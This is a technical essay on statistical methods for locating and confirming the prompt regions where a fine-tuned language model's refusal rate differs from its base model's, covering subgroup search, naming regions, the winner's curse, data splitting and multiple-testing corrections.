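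Resampling produces a set of rules for every run, which can be too many to read. *Using machine learning to advance disparities research* applied Virtual Twins to waiting times for opioid treatment, with race in place of the treatment. The researchers split their data into a part for prediction and a part for the tree, but did so only once because they could not have interpreted 100 trees. That kept the result readable, but they couldn't tell from a single tree how much it depended on the split. A developer can get a readable result and also check its stability by counting how often each prompt falls in a reported region across all the runs. The developer can then read the prompts that were selected in nearly every run and look for one rule that covers them.

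A region can be stable across resamples even if the fine-tune had no effect there. All the resamples come from the same responses, so a group of prompts that happened to get unlucky draws from the fine-tuned model will keep appearing. Resampling works well for detecting a rule whose exact boundary is arbitrary, but only new data can show whether the effect exists.

### Rules for where two models disagree

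Researchers have also built searches specifically for comparing models. The earlier ones compare classifiers that assign each row of a table to a class.

*Controversy Rules* (Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy, 2018) presents a method that takes a table and the predictions of several classifiers, and finds rules describing the rows where the classifiers disagree. The motivating case is a bank that updates its mortgage approval system and wants to know which kinds of customers now get a different decision. The basic score is the average entropy of each row's predictions, which is zero when all the classifiers agree and highest when they split evenly. The paper uses beam search with a width of 25, and each rule has at most three conditions and covers at least 4% of the rows.

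They tested the method on five classifiers of different types. On *Titanic* passenger data, the classifiers disagreed most about the survival of 52 men in first or second class who had boarded at Cherbourg. The average entropy was 0.84 for this group and 0.29 overall, and naive Bayes was often the only classifier to predict that these men survived. A ranked list can also be repetitive. Under another score, four of the six best rules covered the same 455 men outside first class, and three of those four added an upper limit on the fare that excluded none of them.

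With only two models, the entropy of a row is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so the basic score is the disagreement rate. This rate doesn't capture the direction of the change, and it counts sampling noise as disagreement. The search would also reject the weapons requests because they make up only 2% of the prompts, which is below the size limit. Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues also propose a score that is higher for regions where each classifier gives the same answer throughout. This would work badly for refusals, because a base model that refuses 60% of weapons requests is inconsistent within that region. The score would rank the unaffected everyday prompts above both affected groups.

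*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaXplainer, which uses a decision tree instead of a beam search. It takes two classifiers and their training data, labels each row by whether the classifiers disagree, and trains the tree to predict the label. Each leaf that predicts disagreement becomes a rule. In one test, Rida and colleagues retrained a loan-approval classifier after shifting the applicants' ages, salaries and education levels in part of the data. DeltaXplainer returned four rules, each covering 1–2% of the applicants. All four were for salaries above about 170,825, combined with various ranges of age and education.

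DeltaXplainer worked better when the changes were concentrated. In data on electricity prices, an abrupt shift produced disagreements that were close together. With each leaf covering at least 1% of the training data, DeltaXplainer produced between seven and eight rules on average. The rules had a precision of 86%, meaning that the classifiers disagreed on 86% of the rows covered, and a recall of 82%, meaning that the rules covered 82% of all disagreements. When Rida and colleagues instead added random noise, the disagreements were few and scattered. Precision fell to 52% and recall to 25%, and when they raised the minimum leaf size to 10%, DeltaXplainer produced no rules.

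This design needs changes before it is used on sampled responses, because a classification tree normally predicts disagreement only in leaves where more than half of the rows disagree. The two models disagree on about 41% of the weapons requests and 28% of the dose questions, so even with perfect tags the tree would probably return no rules. A regression tree that predicts D doesn't have this threshold.

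### BehaviorBox and the words in a text

BehaviorBox, by Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, applies the idea to language models, but its units are single words in context instead of prompts. It takes a collection of existing text and two models, and measures how much probability each model gives to each word that actually comes next. It then works as follows:

1. Describe each word by an embedding of 768 numbers, plus the two models' probabilities for it.
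2. Train a sparse autoencoder to convert these 770 numbers into 3,000 features, of which about 50 are active for any one word.
3. For each feature, collect up to 50 of the words that activate it most. Keep the feature only if the typical gap between the models is large enough.
4. Have another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, name what the words have in common, then check the name against the examples again. The researchers corrected or discarded names that were still wrong.

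The most relevant comparison, made on about 80 million words, is between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which was trained further for conversation. Overall, the chat version had a much worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at 13.9 compared with 9.9 for the base model. Averaging over all the text hides the fact that the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features BehaviorBox found, including features for narrative style and certain grammatical constructions. The base model did better on features such as source attributions and archival formatting.

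A model that is better at predicting a string in someone else's text may not write that string more often itself. Tjuatja and Neubig tested this with eight strings chosen from the features that separated Llama 2 13B from another model, OLMo 2 13B. In 500 texts from each model, the model that predicted the string better also wrote it significantly more often for six of the eight strings. One of the other two, "morrow", as in "to-morrow", didn't appear in any of the texts. So the features are informative about the models' own writing, but this test compared two unrelated models and used short strings, which are much easier to count than a change in refusals.

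BehaviorBox's regions also differ in kind from the ones a developer needs, because the two models' probabilities help define each feature. BehaviorBox therefore has the same problems as descriptors taken from the fine-tuned model's responses, including exaggerated gaps. It is best for suggesting hypotheses, which is how Tjuatja and Neubig present it. A developer could turn a named feature into a tag for prompts and measure the change on the prompts with that tag.

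### Model ChangeLists

*Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) is the closest precedent for mapping where an update changed a model. Companies that sell access to models often update them with a release note as vague as "general performance and AI quality improvements". The paper proposes publishing a *ChangeList* instead, a searchable report of the slices of data where an update made the model better or worse. Eyuboglu and colleagues built one for each of six commercial updates, three to image taggers from Microsoft, Google and EveryPixel between 2020 and 2022, and three to language models from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 during 2022.

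The study used a paired design, with stored predictions from the old and new versions. D was the difference in loss between the two versions, and the study reported its standard deviation alongside its mean to show how uneven an update was. OpenAI's update raised the average question-answering score by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised the score on 21.2% of the questions and lowered it on 14%.

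An adapted version of a method called Domino finds slices by embedding every example and fitting a mixture model. The mixture model sorts the examples into overlapping clusters using both the embeddings and the losses of the two model versions. A setting controls how much weight the losses get relative to the embeddings. With more weight on the losses, the clusters explain more of the change between versions, but the images or texts in each cluster have less in common. Domino then proposes a name for each cluster by choosing the candidate phrase whose embedding is closest to the cluster's center.

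A person then edits the name and labels a few examples as fitting it or not. The system uses these labels to estimate how well the name and the slice match. If the match is poor, it can retrain the slice to agree better with the labels.

For the image taggers, Eyuboglu and colleagues found 113 slices, and on 103 of them at least one tagger's accuracy changed significantly after a correction for the number of slices tested. They found 63 significant declines, 52 of them larger than 5 percentage points. Google's tagger improved overall after its update, but its accuracy at tagging people fell by 17.7 points in black-and-white photos and by 40.9 points in photos of people playing baseball. EveryPixel's tagger got slightly worse overall, so the paper can't be quite right to describe all 63 declines as cases where an update helped on average and hurt a slice.

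The results for language models were much weaker. The researchers found 31 slices in 4,470 questions, and none of the 11 declines was statistically significant. Comparing the two versions of OpenAI's model comes closest here to comparing a base model with its fine-tune, because the newer version is described as having extra training from human feedback. Its score rose by 0.15 on 52 geography questions and fell by 0.05 on 57 basketball questions. With so few questions, the drop in basketball could easily be due to chance.

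Text was also harder to slice. The clusters Domino found among the questions gave the researchers ideas, but the names didn't describe the clusters well. The researchers ended up asking another language model whether each question was about, say, biology, and using the answers to define the slice. A developer working with prompts should probably expect the same and treat embedding clusters as a source of ideas for tags.

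For the image taggers, the slices explained only 5% to 17% of the variance in D, which Eyuboglu and colleagues present as a sign that a complete set is hard to find. With sampled responses, however, even a perfect set of regions can explain little of the variance. In the weapons example, the true regions explain only about 7%.

They also interviewed eight people who build or use such models, including engineers, product managers and data scientists. All eight said a ChangeList could persuade them not to adopt an update, and six thought slices were a good way to communicate changes. One said a ChangeList's value depended on the quality of the automatic grouping, and another felt overwhelmed by the number of pictures. The participants were reacting to the researchers' demonstration and didn't name or check any slices themselves, so the interviews show demand for such reports but not whether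 people would interpret them correctly.

### A name covers different prompts from the region

The name a developer gives a region can cover different prompts from the ones the search found, and the developer will act on the name. Suppose a search finds a cluster of 300 questions about medicine doses, where the refusal rate rose by 20 percentage points. The developer reads a few and calls the region "health questions". That name also covers 900 questions about diet, sleep and exercise, which the fine-tune didn't affect. The average rise across all 1,200 health questions is 300 × 20 / 1,200, or 5 points. A developer who reports a 20-point rise on health questions therefore overstates it by a factor of four, even though the search result was correct.

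Precision and recall describe the mismatch. In Model ChangeLists, a name's precision is the share of prompts in the region that fit the name, and its recall is the share of prompts fitting the name that are in the region. "Health questions" has perfect precision here, since every prompt in the cluster fits it, but a recall of only 25%. If r is the recall, then

effect over the name = r × (effect on its prompts inside the region) + (1 − r) × (effect on its prompts outside)

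which gives 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0 = 5 points. A name can also be too narrow. "Ibuprofen questions" might have a recall of 100% and an effect of 20 points, but if only 60 of the 300 prompts mention ibuprofen, its precision is 20%. The developer might then fix the ibuprofen questions and miss the other 240.

Precision is easy to estimate by labeling a random sample from the region. Recall is harder because the prompts that the name covers outside the region may be rare. If they make up 1% of the prompts outside the region, a random sample of 200 of those prompts will contain about two. Eyuboglu and colleagues solved this by ranking the examples by similarity to the name, sampling more heavily near the top, and weighting the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

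All 15 image slices they checked this way had a precision of at least 93%, but recall went as low as 63%. The lowest recall was for "stop signs", the slice behind one of their most striking results, a drop of more than 60 points in the accuracy of Google's tagger. More than a third of the stop signs were outside the slice. If the update made no difference to those, a 60-point drop in the slice would be a drop of about 38 points across all stop signs, which would still be alarming. The researchers note that a user might reject this slice because of its low recall.

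The safest way to check a region's name is to turn it into a yes-or-no question, have a tagger answer it for every prompt, and estimate the effect again on the "yes" prompts that weren't used in the search. As before, the tagger should see only the prompt. If the effect drops sharply, as it does for "health questions", the developer needs a more specific name.

### Whether people understand the regions

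People are worse at describing regions than one might expect. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 computer science students groups of photos in which an image model often failed to detect an object. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected new photos that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below normal.

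Only 51% of the 136 descriptions that could be checked were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, and only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. So a search can help people find real weaknesses, but about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong even with Domino.

Descriptions that matched most of the photos were no more likely to be correct. Each student saw 20 photos per group and marked the ones that matched their description. When at least 15 matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two search methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the methods look for errors, so they can group together the failures from a kind of photo that the model usually handles well.

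The same could easily happen with a fine-tune. Among the 9,400 everyday prompts, the fine-tuned model will by chance refuse about 184 that the original model answers. If 15 of those are about cooking, a method that uses the responses to form clusters might group them. The cluster would be coherent, with an average change score of 1, and "cooking questions" would describe it well, even though the fine-tune had no effect on cooking questions. Searching with descriptors that don't depend on the responses prevents this, because any rule that covers the 15 refusals will also cover similar questions that the model answered. The developer should look at those answered prompts too when reading a region.

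Readers also disagreed with each other. Johnson and colleagues showed each group to three students, and for the two search methods, the three descriptions were all equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time. The students were describing everyday objects such as trains and broccoli, and people may find it harder to agree on subtle differences between prompts. A developer could use the disagreement by asking several people, or several language models, to name the same region, and then measuring the effect among the prompts that each name describes.

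Names for sparse features need similar caution. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features from inside small language models, naming each after the token that appeared unusually often when the feature was active. This naming test rejected all 16 meaningless features the researchers constructed. They then removed each named feature's contribution and checked whether the model got worse specifically at predicting that token. It did for 45% of the 405 named features they compared, and for 0.5% of matched controls. The names were therefore informative, but more than half failed this second test. These features are parts of a network rather than regions of prompts, so the exact rate won't carry over to a fine-tune.

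A developer can test a region's name in a similar way by changing the prompts. If the name is "asks about a medicine dose", they can rewrite the questions to ask what the medicine is for, leave everything else the same, and run both models again. If refusals still rise by 20 points, the fine-tuned model is probably reacting to the mention of a medicine, and the name is too narrow.

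## Estimating the effect in a region the data selected

A search ranks regions by measured change, largest first. Each measured change is the true effect plus chance variation, and a region is more likely to rank near the top if chance increased its measured change. The true effects in the top regions are therefore usually smaller than the measured changes. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

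### How much chance adds

Suppose a developer checks 500 separate regions of 200 prompts each. The fine-tune changed nothing in any of them, and both models refuse 2% of the time. Each region's average change score has a true value of zero and a standard error of 1.4 points, but the largest of the 500 scores will typically show a rise of about 4 points. In that region, the base model might have refused 2 prompts and the fine-tuned model 10. The usual 95% interval then runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. It excludes the true value of zero because the formula assumes that the developer chose the region before seeing the data.

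The table shows roughly how large the biggest chance rise is for other searches of unaffected regions.

| Regions searched | 50 prompts each | 200 prompts each | 800 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 500 | 9 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 12 points | 6 points | 3 points |

Regions in a real search overlap, so the exaggeration is somewhat smaller than the number of rules suggests.

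Chance also inflates estimates of real effects. Suppose refusals really rose by 20 points, from 5% to 25%, in a region with 40 prompts, where the standard error is 7.7 points. If the developer reports only regions with estimates at least three standard errors above zero, this region qualifies only when its estimate is at least 23 points. That happens about 35% of the time, and the average estimate in those cases is about 28 points. The inflation is much smaller for the 400 dose questions, where a 20-point effect is more than eight standard errors from zero.

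These errors accumulate when someone adds up the selected effects. *MUSE* (2025) cites work by Lee and Shen on A/B testing, which found that totaling the effects of only the significant experiments can overstate their overall impact. A developer who totals the extra refusals over all the reported regions would make the same mistake.

The winner's curse can reverse the sign of an effect. In *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, León and Anderson (2026) simulated clinical trials based on data from breast cancer patients. They measured the treatment's effect by the hazard ratio, which is above 1 if treated patients relapse faster. When the true ratio in the subgroup was 1, three search methods, including a causal forest, overstated it by 57–63%. In another simulation, the treatment helped the subgroup, with a true ratio of 0.75, but one method's estimate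 averaged 1.59. A search for increased refusals could report a rise where refusals had fallen slightly.

### Searching on one set and estimating on another

The simplest remedy is to estimate the effect on prompts that the search never used:

1. Before looking at any responses, randomly divide the prompts into a discovery set and a confirmation set.
2. Run any search on the discovery set, and write down the exact rule for each region worth reporting.
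3. Apply the rules to the confirmation set, and calculate the mean change score and its standard error in each region.
4. Report all of these results, including the disappointing ones.

Athey and Imbens explain that ordinary estimates and intervals then work as they would for regions fixed in advance, no matter how many rules the search tested. The new estimate for the unaffected region with the 4-point rise would average zero.

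This guarantee applies to each region separately. If the developer confirms ten regions and then highlights the largest result, the winner's curse returns on a smaller scale. With ten unaffected regions of 200 confirmation prompts each, the largest estimated rise averages about 2 points. The curse also returns if the developer rewrites a rule after seeing its confirmation result and tests it again on the same prompts. Splitting doesn't test whether a rule has the right boundary. In the earlier example of "health questions", an honest estimate would correctly give 5 points, even though the effect came entirely from a 20-point rise on the questions about medicine doses.

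The main drawback of splitting the data is the smaller sample. An even split leaves 200 of the 400 dose questions for confirmation, and a 20-point effect is still 5.8 standard errors from zero. In a region with 40 prompts, only 20 are left, and the same effect is 1.8 standard errors from zero. A search on one half would probably miss the effect, and the 20 prompts in the other half would be too few to confirm it.

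### Honest trees and forests

An honest causal tree divides the data this way by design. It uses one half to choose the tree's splits and the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf. An *adaptive* tree uses all the data for both. In three simulated experiments by Athey and Imbens, 90% intervals from adaptive causal trees contained the true effect only 80–85% of the time, compared with 89–90% for honest ones. But if a developer then picks out the leaf with the most extreme estimate to report, honesty does not correct for that second selection.

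In an honest forest, each tree divides its own random subsample in two, using one half to place the splits and the other to estimate the effects in the leaves. A prompt used to place splits in one tree may be used to estimate effects in another, so the forest as a whole uses the same outcomes for both purposes. The guarantee that Wager and Athey prove for a prompt chosen in advance therefore doesn't extend to a region that the developer chooses using the forest, for example with a shallow summary tree. The developer still needs a confirmation set that no tree has used.

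Honesty does prevent a serious error inside the forest. Wager and Athey simulated an experiment in which a random 5% of treated units had a large response, much as a fine-tuned model might refuse a random 5% of prompts. None of the ten descriptors was related to the response, so the true effect was the same everywhere. Honest forests were unbiased, but adaptive forests with a minimum leaf size of one were badly biased in a corner of the descriptor space, and the bias grew with more data. The adaptive trees had isolated the extreme units, which often ended up in the corners.

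### Whether honesty costs accuracy

Honest estimation leaves less data for finding the regions. In Athey and Imbens's simulations, an adaptive causal tree that used all 1,000 units both to find the regions and to estimate their effects had 7–24% less squared error than an honest tree that used 500 units for each task.

Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) compared the two approaches on a much larger scale in *Honesty in Causal Forests*. They took 7,500 datasets from a 2016 competition, which combine 58 real descriptors from an infant health program with simulated outcomes, and reassigned the treatment at random. They trained an honest and an adaptive forest on 4,000 units from each dataset, tuned each forest's minimum leaf size separately, and dropped 496 datasets where neither forest detected any variation in the effect. On the remaining 7,004, the adaptive forest predicted the effects more accurately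 about 75% of the time. Where the effects varied strongly relative to the noise, the honest forest needed up to 27% more data to do as well. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, it needed about 7% less. The average gap in accuracy was also larger when the adaptive forest was the worse choice than when the honest forest was.

Their explanation is easiest to see in a tree with one split. Suppose refusals rise by 10 points on prompts with a certain tag and fall by 10 points on the rest, and no other tag matters. An honest tree, which chooses its split with half the data, might pick the right tag 60% of the time. When it picks a wrong one, it estimates zero on average, so its estimates for the tagged prompts average 6 points overall. An adaptive tree might pick the right tag 80% of the time. It is more likely to pick the right tag when chance has exaggerated the difference, so its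 estimate in those cases might average 11 points. Its overall average is then 8.8 points, closer to the true 10.

A developer reports the tagged prompts as a region only when the tree has picked that tag. In those cases the honest estimate averages 10 points, which is correct, and the adaptive estimate averages 11. An adaptive tree can therefore predict τ(x) better over all prompts and still overstate the effect in the region it finds. Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend adaptive forests as the default for prediction, but note that theory supports honest forests for confidence intervals and tests. They suggest an analyst who needs both could fit one forest of each kind.

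Earlier simulations gave mixed results on honesty. *What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?* (Dandl and colleagues, 2022) found that honesty helped in two setups with strong or complicated confounding, made the results slightly worse in a third, and made every kind of forest worse in a fourth. Brantner, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Methods That Combine Multiple Randomized Trials*, took this as evidence for adaptive forests in trials and left honesty out of their main simulations, partly because it requires large samples. Paired data has no confounding, so the two setups where honesty helped provide little evidence about a fine-tune.

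Tuning may explain some of the disagreement. In another simulation by Wager and Athey, the two kinds of forest had similar errors at their best settings. The honest forest did well over a wide range of minimum leaf sizes, including a minimum of one. The adaptive forest needed a minimum of about 64, far above the usual defaults, and with a minimum of one it did worse than averaging the 50 nearest neighbors.

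Tiny leaves remain a problem with or without honesty. Cattaneo and colleagues prove a lower bound on a tree's worst error anywhere, and honesty improves that bound only by a factor that grows like √(log log n), which is about 1.5 for 10,000 prompts and 1.6 for a million. When they simulated 1,000 units with no effect anywhere, both honest and non-honest trees had larger errors near the edges of the descriptor space and when the trees were deeper. These results are a good reason to require a minimum number of confirmation prompts, but they don't weaken the case for estimating the effect in a large region on separate data.

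### Using every prompt for both jobs

*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost data. The developer divides the prompts into, say, five parts, searches four of them, and uses the fifth to estimate the effect in the region the search selected. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then average the five estimates. Every prompt contributes to the average, but none is used both to choose a region and to estimate the effect there. With the 500 unaffected regions, the result would be zero on average instead of 4 points.

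However, the average describes the search procedure instead of a particular region. If four of the searches find the dose questions and the fifth finds an unaffected group, the average will be about 16 points, which is not the effect in either group. The average is a fair estimate of the effect this search typically finds with four fifths of the data, but the developer can't use it as the estimate for the region that a final search of all the prompts returns.

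The R-learner's held-out predictions are also a form of cross-fitting. León and Anderson point out that cross-fitting the predictions doesn't remove the winner's curse if the analyst then looks for the region with the largest effect, because choosing the maximum exaggerates the estimate.

With a single split, the result also depends on luck. If a region has 40 prompts, anywhere from 14 to 26 could easily land in the confirmation set. The developer can repeat the whole procedure with many random splits, but picking the most favorable one would be another search. Instead, the developer can take the median of the splits' p-values and double it. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the fine-tune had no effect. If the fine-tune affected none of the regions, the doubled median will fall below 5% at most 5% of the time, however much the splits overlap.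 Chernozhukov and colleagues use medians over many splits in a similar way. Since each split may produce a different region, a small doubled median suggests that the search is finding something real but doesn't confirm any particular region.

Splitting a region only after the search has chosen it gives much weaker protection. One of León and Anderson's methods keeps a subgroup only if both halves show a harmful effect in at least 90% of random splits. They show that this is nearly the same as requiring the ordinary estimate to be a certain number of standard errors above the threshold, so the splits add no independent evidence. The unaffected region with 2 refusals from one model and 10 from the other would pass if the refusals were on 12 different prompts, because both halves would show a rise in 96% of splits.

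### Correcting the estimate without a split

León and Anderson instead estimate how much the search exaggerated and subtract it. With paired data, their method would work like this:

1. List the candidate regions without using any outcomes, and calculate the mean change score in each.
2. Give every prompt a random weight, and recalculate all the means. Regions that share prompts will move together, as they would in a new sample.
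3. Apply the selection rule to the recalculated means, and record how far the new winner's mean has moved from its original value.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and subtract the average movement from the reported effect.

The selection rule has to rank regions by the same quantity the developer reports. If a causal forest proposes the regions, the developer should rank them again by mean change score before applying the correction.

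In the simulations where the three methods had overstated the hazard ratio by 57–63%, the corrected estimates were within 10% of the true value on average. But León and Anderson's formula for the remaining bias implies that, with 500 equally unaffected regions, the correction removes about 71% of the exaggeration, so a chance rise of 4 points would shrink to a little over 1. In their analysis of the real breast cancer data, two versions of the correction gave hazard ratios of 1.94 and 1.44 for the same subgroup. The correction also doesn't reduce false discoveries. With deliberately lenient thresholds, the three methods reported a harmful subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of simulated trials that had none.

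*Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) includes another correction, for the subgroup with the largest estimated effect. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections for randomized experiments and concludes that the best choice depends on the analyst's goal and on how large the effects are likely to be. A developer who can collect more prompts has less need for these corrections.

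### Collecting new prompts for a candidate region

Medical researchers who find a promising subgroup may need a new trial to confirm it, which can take years. A developer can often collect new prompts and run both models on them the same day.

Suppose a search finds a region of 40 prompts where the rate of a behavior rises from 5% to 25%. The rise divided by its standard error, z, is 2.6. That z would be fairly convincing for a region named in advance, but a search of 500 unaffected regions would find about two with a z at least that high. If the effect really is 20 points, 100 new prompts from the region would give a z of about 4.1. The search didn't use those prompts, so the new estimate needs no correction for it.

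The number of new prompts needed for an expected z is

n = z² × Var(D) / effect²

An expected z of 4 requires 94 prompts for a 20-point effect and 280 for a 10-point effect, from 5% to 15%. The discovery estimate is probably too high, so the developer should plan for a smaller effect.

The best source of new prompts is more of the same traffic. If 40 of the original 10,000 prompts fall in the region (0.4%), the developer would have to tag about 25,000 more to find 100 that match the rule. Only those 100 prompts need responses, one per prompt from each model.

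An even quicker check is to run both models again on the original 40 prompts. This removes the chance variation from sampling the old responses, and ten new responses from each model per prompt would give a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the region ranked at the top because of lucky responses, the rise would mostly disappear. If the rise remains, the developer knows that the fine-tune affected those 40 prompts, but not whether it affected others that fit the rule.

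When real prompts are scarce, the developer can write new ones or have a language model write them. The estimate then applies to the written prompts, which may differ from real traffic even if they all fit the rule. Suppose the refusal rate rose by 40 percentage points on questions about the *maximum* dose of a medicine and not at all on other dose questions. If half of the real dose questions ask about the maximum but 90% of the written ones do, the average rise is 20 points on the real questions and 36 on the written ones. This mismatch is likely when the writer has just read the most affected prompts from the discovery set, because the new prompts will tend to copy whatever those had in common. Written prompts are useful for learning what triggers the change, but real ones, where available, are better for estimating its size.

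### Near-duplicates in both sets

Random splitting works poorly when the data contains many near-copies of a prompt. Suppose a pharmacy app sends thousands of questions that differ only in the drug's name, and the fine-tune raised the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on this template and nowhere else. If the template makes up 30% of a region called "dose questions", a random split puts copies in both sets, and both show a rise of about 18 points. That estimate is correct for this traffic, but the developer will probably conclude that the fine-tuned model refuses dose questions in general, when the increase came only from one template. If the app closes and the template's share falls to 3%, the region's rise will drop below 2 points.

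Copies of a prompt can also carry chance variation from one set to the other. If the developer stores each response and reuses it when the prompt reappears, a chance refusal in the discovery set will also count in the confirmation set. The same can happen at temperature zero, where identical prompts usually get identical responses.

The developer should therefore group related prompts before splitting the data and keep each group in one set. Prompts can be related because they share a template, a user or a conversation, or because their embeddings are very similar. Keeping them together is better than deleting them, because deletion would change each region's share of the traffic. The developer should also compare any new prompts with the discovery set, especially if a language model wrote them after seeing examples, because it may have paraphrased those examples.

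The developer can safely use the prompts from both sets together to build descriptors, such as topic clusters or length cutoffs, as long as no outcomes are involved. But if the developer invents a tag after reading responses from both sets, the responses to the confirmation prompts have influenced the choice of region, and the developer would need new prompts to estimate the effect there.

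## Testing many regions without being fooled

A confirmation set gives the developer an unbiased estimate for each region, but some estimates will still look significant by chance. If the fine-tune changed nothing in 500 regions and the developer tests each one at the 5% level, about 25 will appear to have changed. Testing three more outcomes in every region, such as length, tone and hedging, raises the expected number of false findings to 100.

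Even 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding, as Bao, Han and Wang (2021) calculate in *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments*.

### Three ways to correct for many tests

A correction makes each test harder to pass. The right one depends on which error rate the developer wants to limit. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of reporting at least one false finding. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

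All three standard procedures start from the p-values of the m tests:

- Bonferroni: report every region whose p-value is at most α/m.
- Holm: sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. Stop at the first failure and report the regions before it.
- Benjamini-Hochberg: sort the p-values in the same way, find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, and report the first k regions.

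Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate at or below α, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. Suppose a developer tests ten regions with α and q both at 5%, and four of the p-values are above 0.05. The table shows the other six p-values and each procedure's threshold for them.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
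| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, the developer would report all six regions. Bonferroni leaves two, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five. The region at rank 4 misses its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but the developer still reports it because the region at rank 5 passes.

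With 500 regions, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, or a z of about 3.9. The dose questions, with a 20-point effect and 200 confirmation prompts, pass (z = 5.8), but a region with the same effect and only 40 prompts fails (z = 2.6). Benjamini-Hochberg would pass the smaller region only if about 90 other regions had p-values as low.

A fairly small number of extra prompts solves this problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, the developer needs about 47 prompts if they test one region, 79 if they test ten, and 132 if they test 500. They need to correct only for the regions they test on the confirmation set, however many rules the search scored on the discovery set, so testing ten promising rules at confirmation is much better than testing 500.

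### When the regions overlap

A search often returns several versions of the same region, such as "mentions a medicine" and "mentions a medicine and asks for an amount". These share prompts, so the random errors in their estimates tend to go in the same direction. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid but are stricter than necessary. If the 500 regions are near-copies of 50 distinct ones, a z of about 3.3 would be enough.

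The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Overlapping regions usually meet this condition if the developer tests only for rises, but may not if the developer tests whether each region differs from the average, since short prompts can only be above average if longer ones are below it. The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant works under any dependence, but it divides the limit q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 500 tests this sum is 6.8, so a 5% limit becomes as strict as a 0.7% limit under Benjamini-Hochberg.

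Overlap also changes what the false discovery rate means. Suppose the developer reports 19 slightly different rules for the dose questions and one false region about cooking. Only 5% of the reported regions are false, but the 20 regions represent two findings, and one is wrong. The copies also make the false finding easier to report, because the p-value threshold rises as more regions pass. With 500 tests and q at 5%, the threshold is 0.0002 if two regions pass and 0.002 if twenty do. The developer should therefore merge near-copies before testing, for example by keeping one rule from each group with a high Jaccard index.

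### Swapping the models' labels within pairs

With paired data, the developer can measure how large a result chance would produce. If the fine-tune changed nothing, it's arbitrary which of the two responses to a prompt carries the label "fine-tuned". A permutation test uses this fact:

1. For every prompt, flip a coin. On heads, swap the labels on its two responses, which reverses the sign of D.
2. Recalculate z for every region, and record the largest.
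3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report a region only if its real z is higher than the largest z in 95% of the shuffled datasets.

This controls the family-wise error rate and accounts for overlap, because regions that share prompts also share coin flips. The threshold will be near 3.9 for 500 separate regions and lower if the regions are near-copies of each other. The developer can also rerun an entire search, even one that uses a causal forest, on each shuffled dataset to test the best region without a confirmation set. The estimated effect in that region would still tend to be exaggerated because of the winner's curse.

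For refusals in a single region, the developer can calculate the p-value exactly. The calculation uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, and under the null hypothesis each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test uses the same idea. In the earlier unaffected region of 200 prompts, the base model alone refused 2 prompts and the fine-tuned model alone refused 10. The exact p-value, the probability of a split at least that uneven, is 3.9%, whereas the usual z formula gives 1.9%.

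Under the exact calculation, a strict threshold also requires a lot of data. For a p-value below 0.0001, a region needs at least 15 prompts that only the fine-tuned model refused, even if there are none that only the base model refused. A region with 40 prompts and a 20-point effect would typically have only about 11 disagreements in total.

Shuffling can't detect a systematic difference in how the developer collected the two sets of responses, such as a different system prompt. Detecting one still requires comparing the base model with itself. Bao and colleagues ran a similar check on users by comparing two groups that both received the ordinary product, and found no significant differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test on two samples from the same model.

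### Similar prompts count as less evidence

All these corrections assume the p-values are right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the standard error is half what it should be, a reported z of 3.9 is really 1.95. About 5% of unaffected regions will exceed 1.95 by chance, so the developer would again get about 25 false findings in 500 regions.

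Similar prompts are one cause. The developer can resample whole groups of related prompts instead of using the clustered standard error that Miller recommends. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this in its bootstrap, drawing groups at random with replacement and keeping all the items in each. It also treats repeated answers to the same question as a group.

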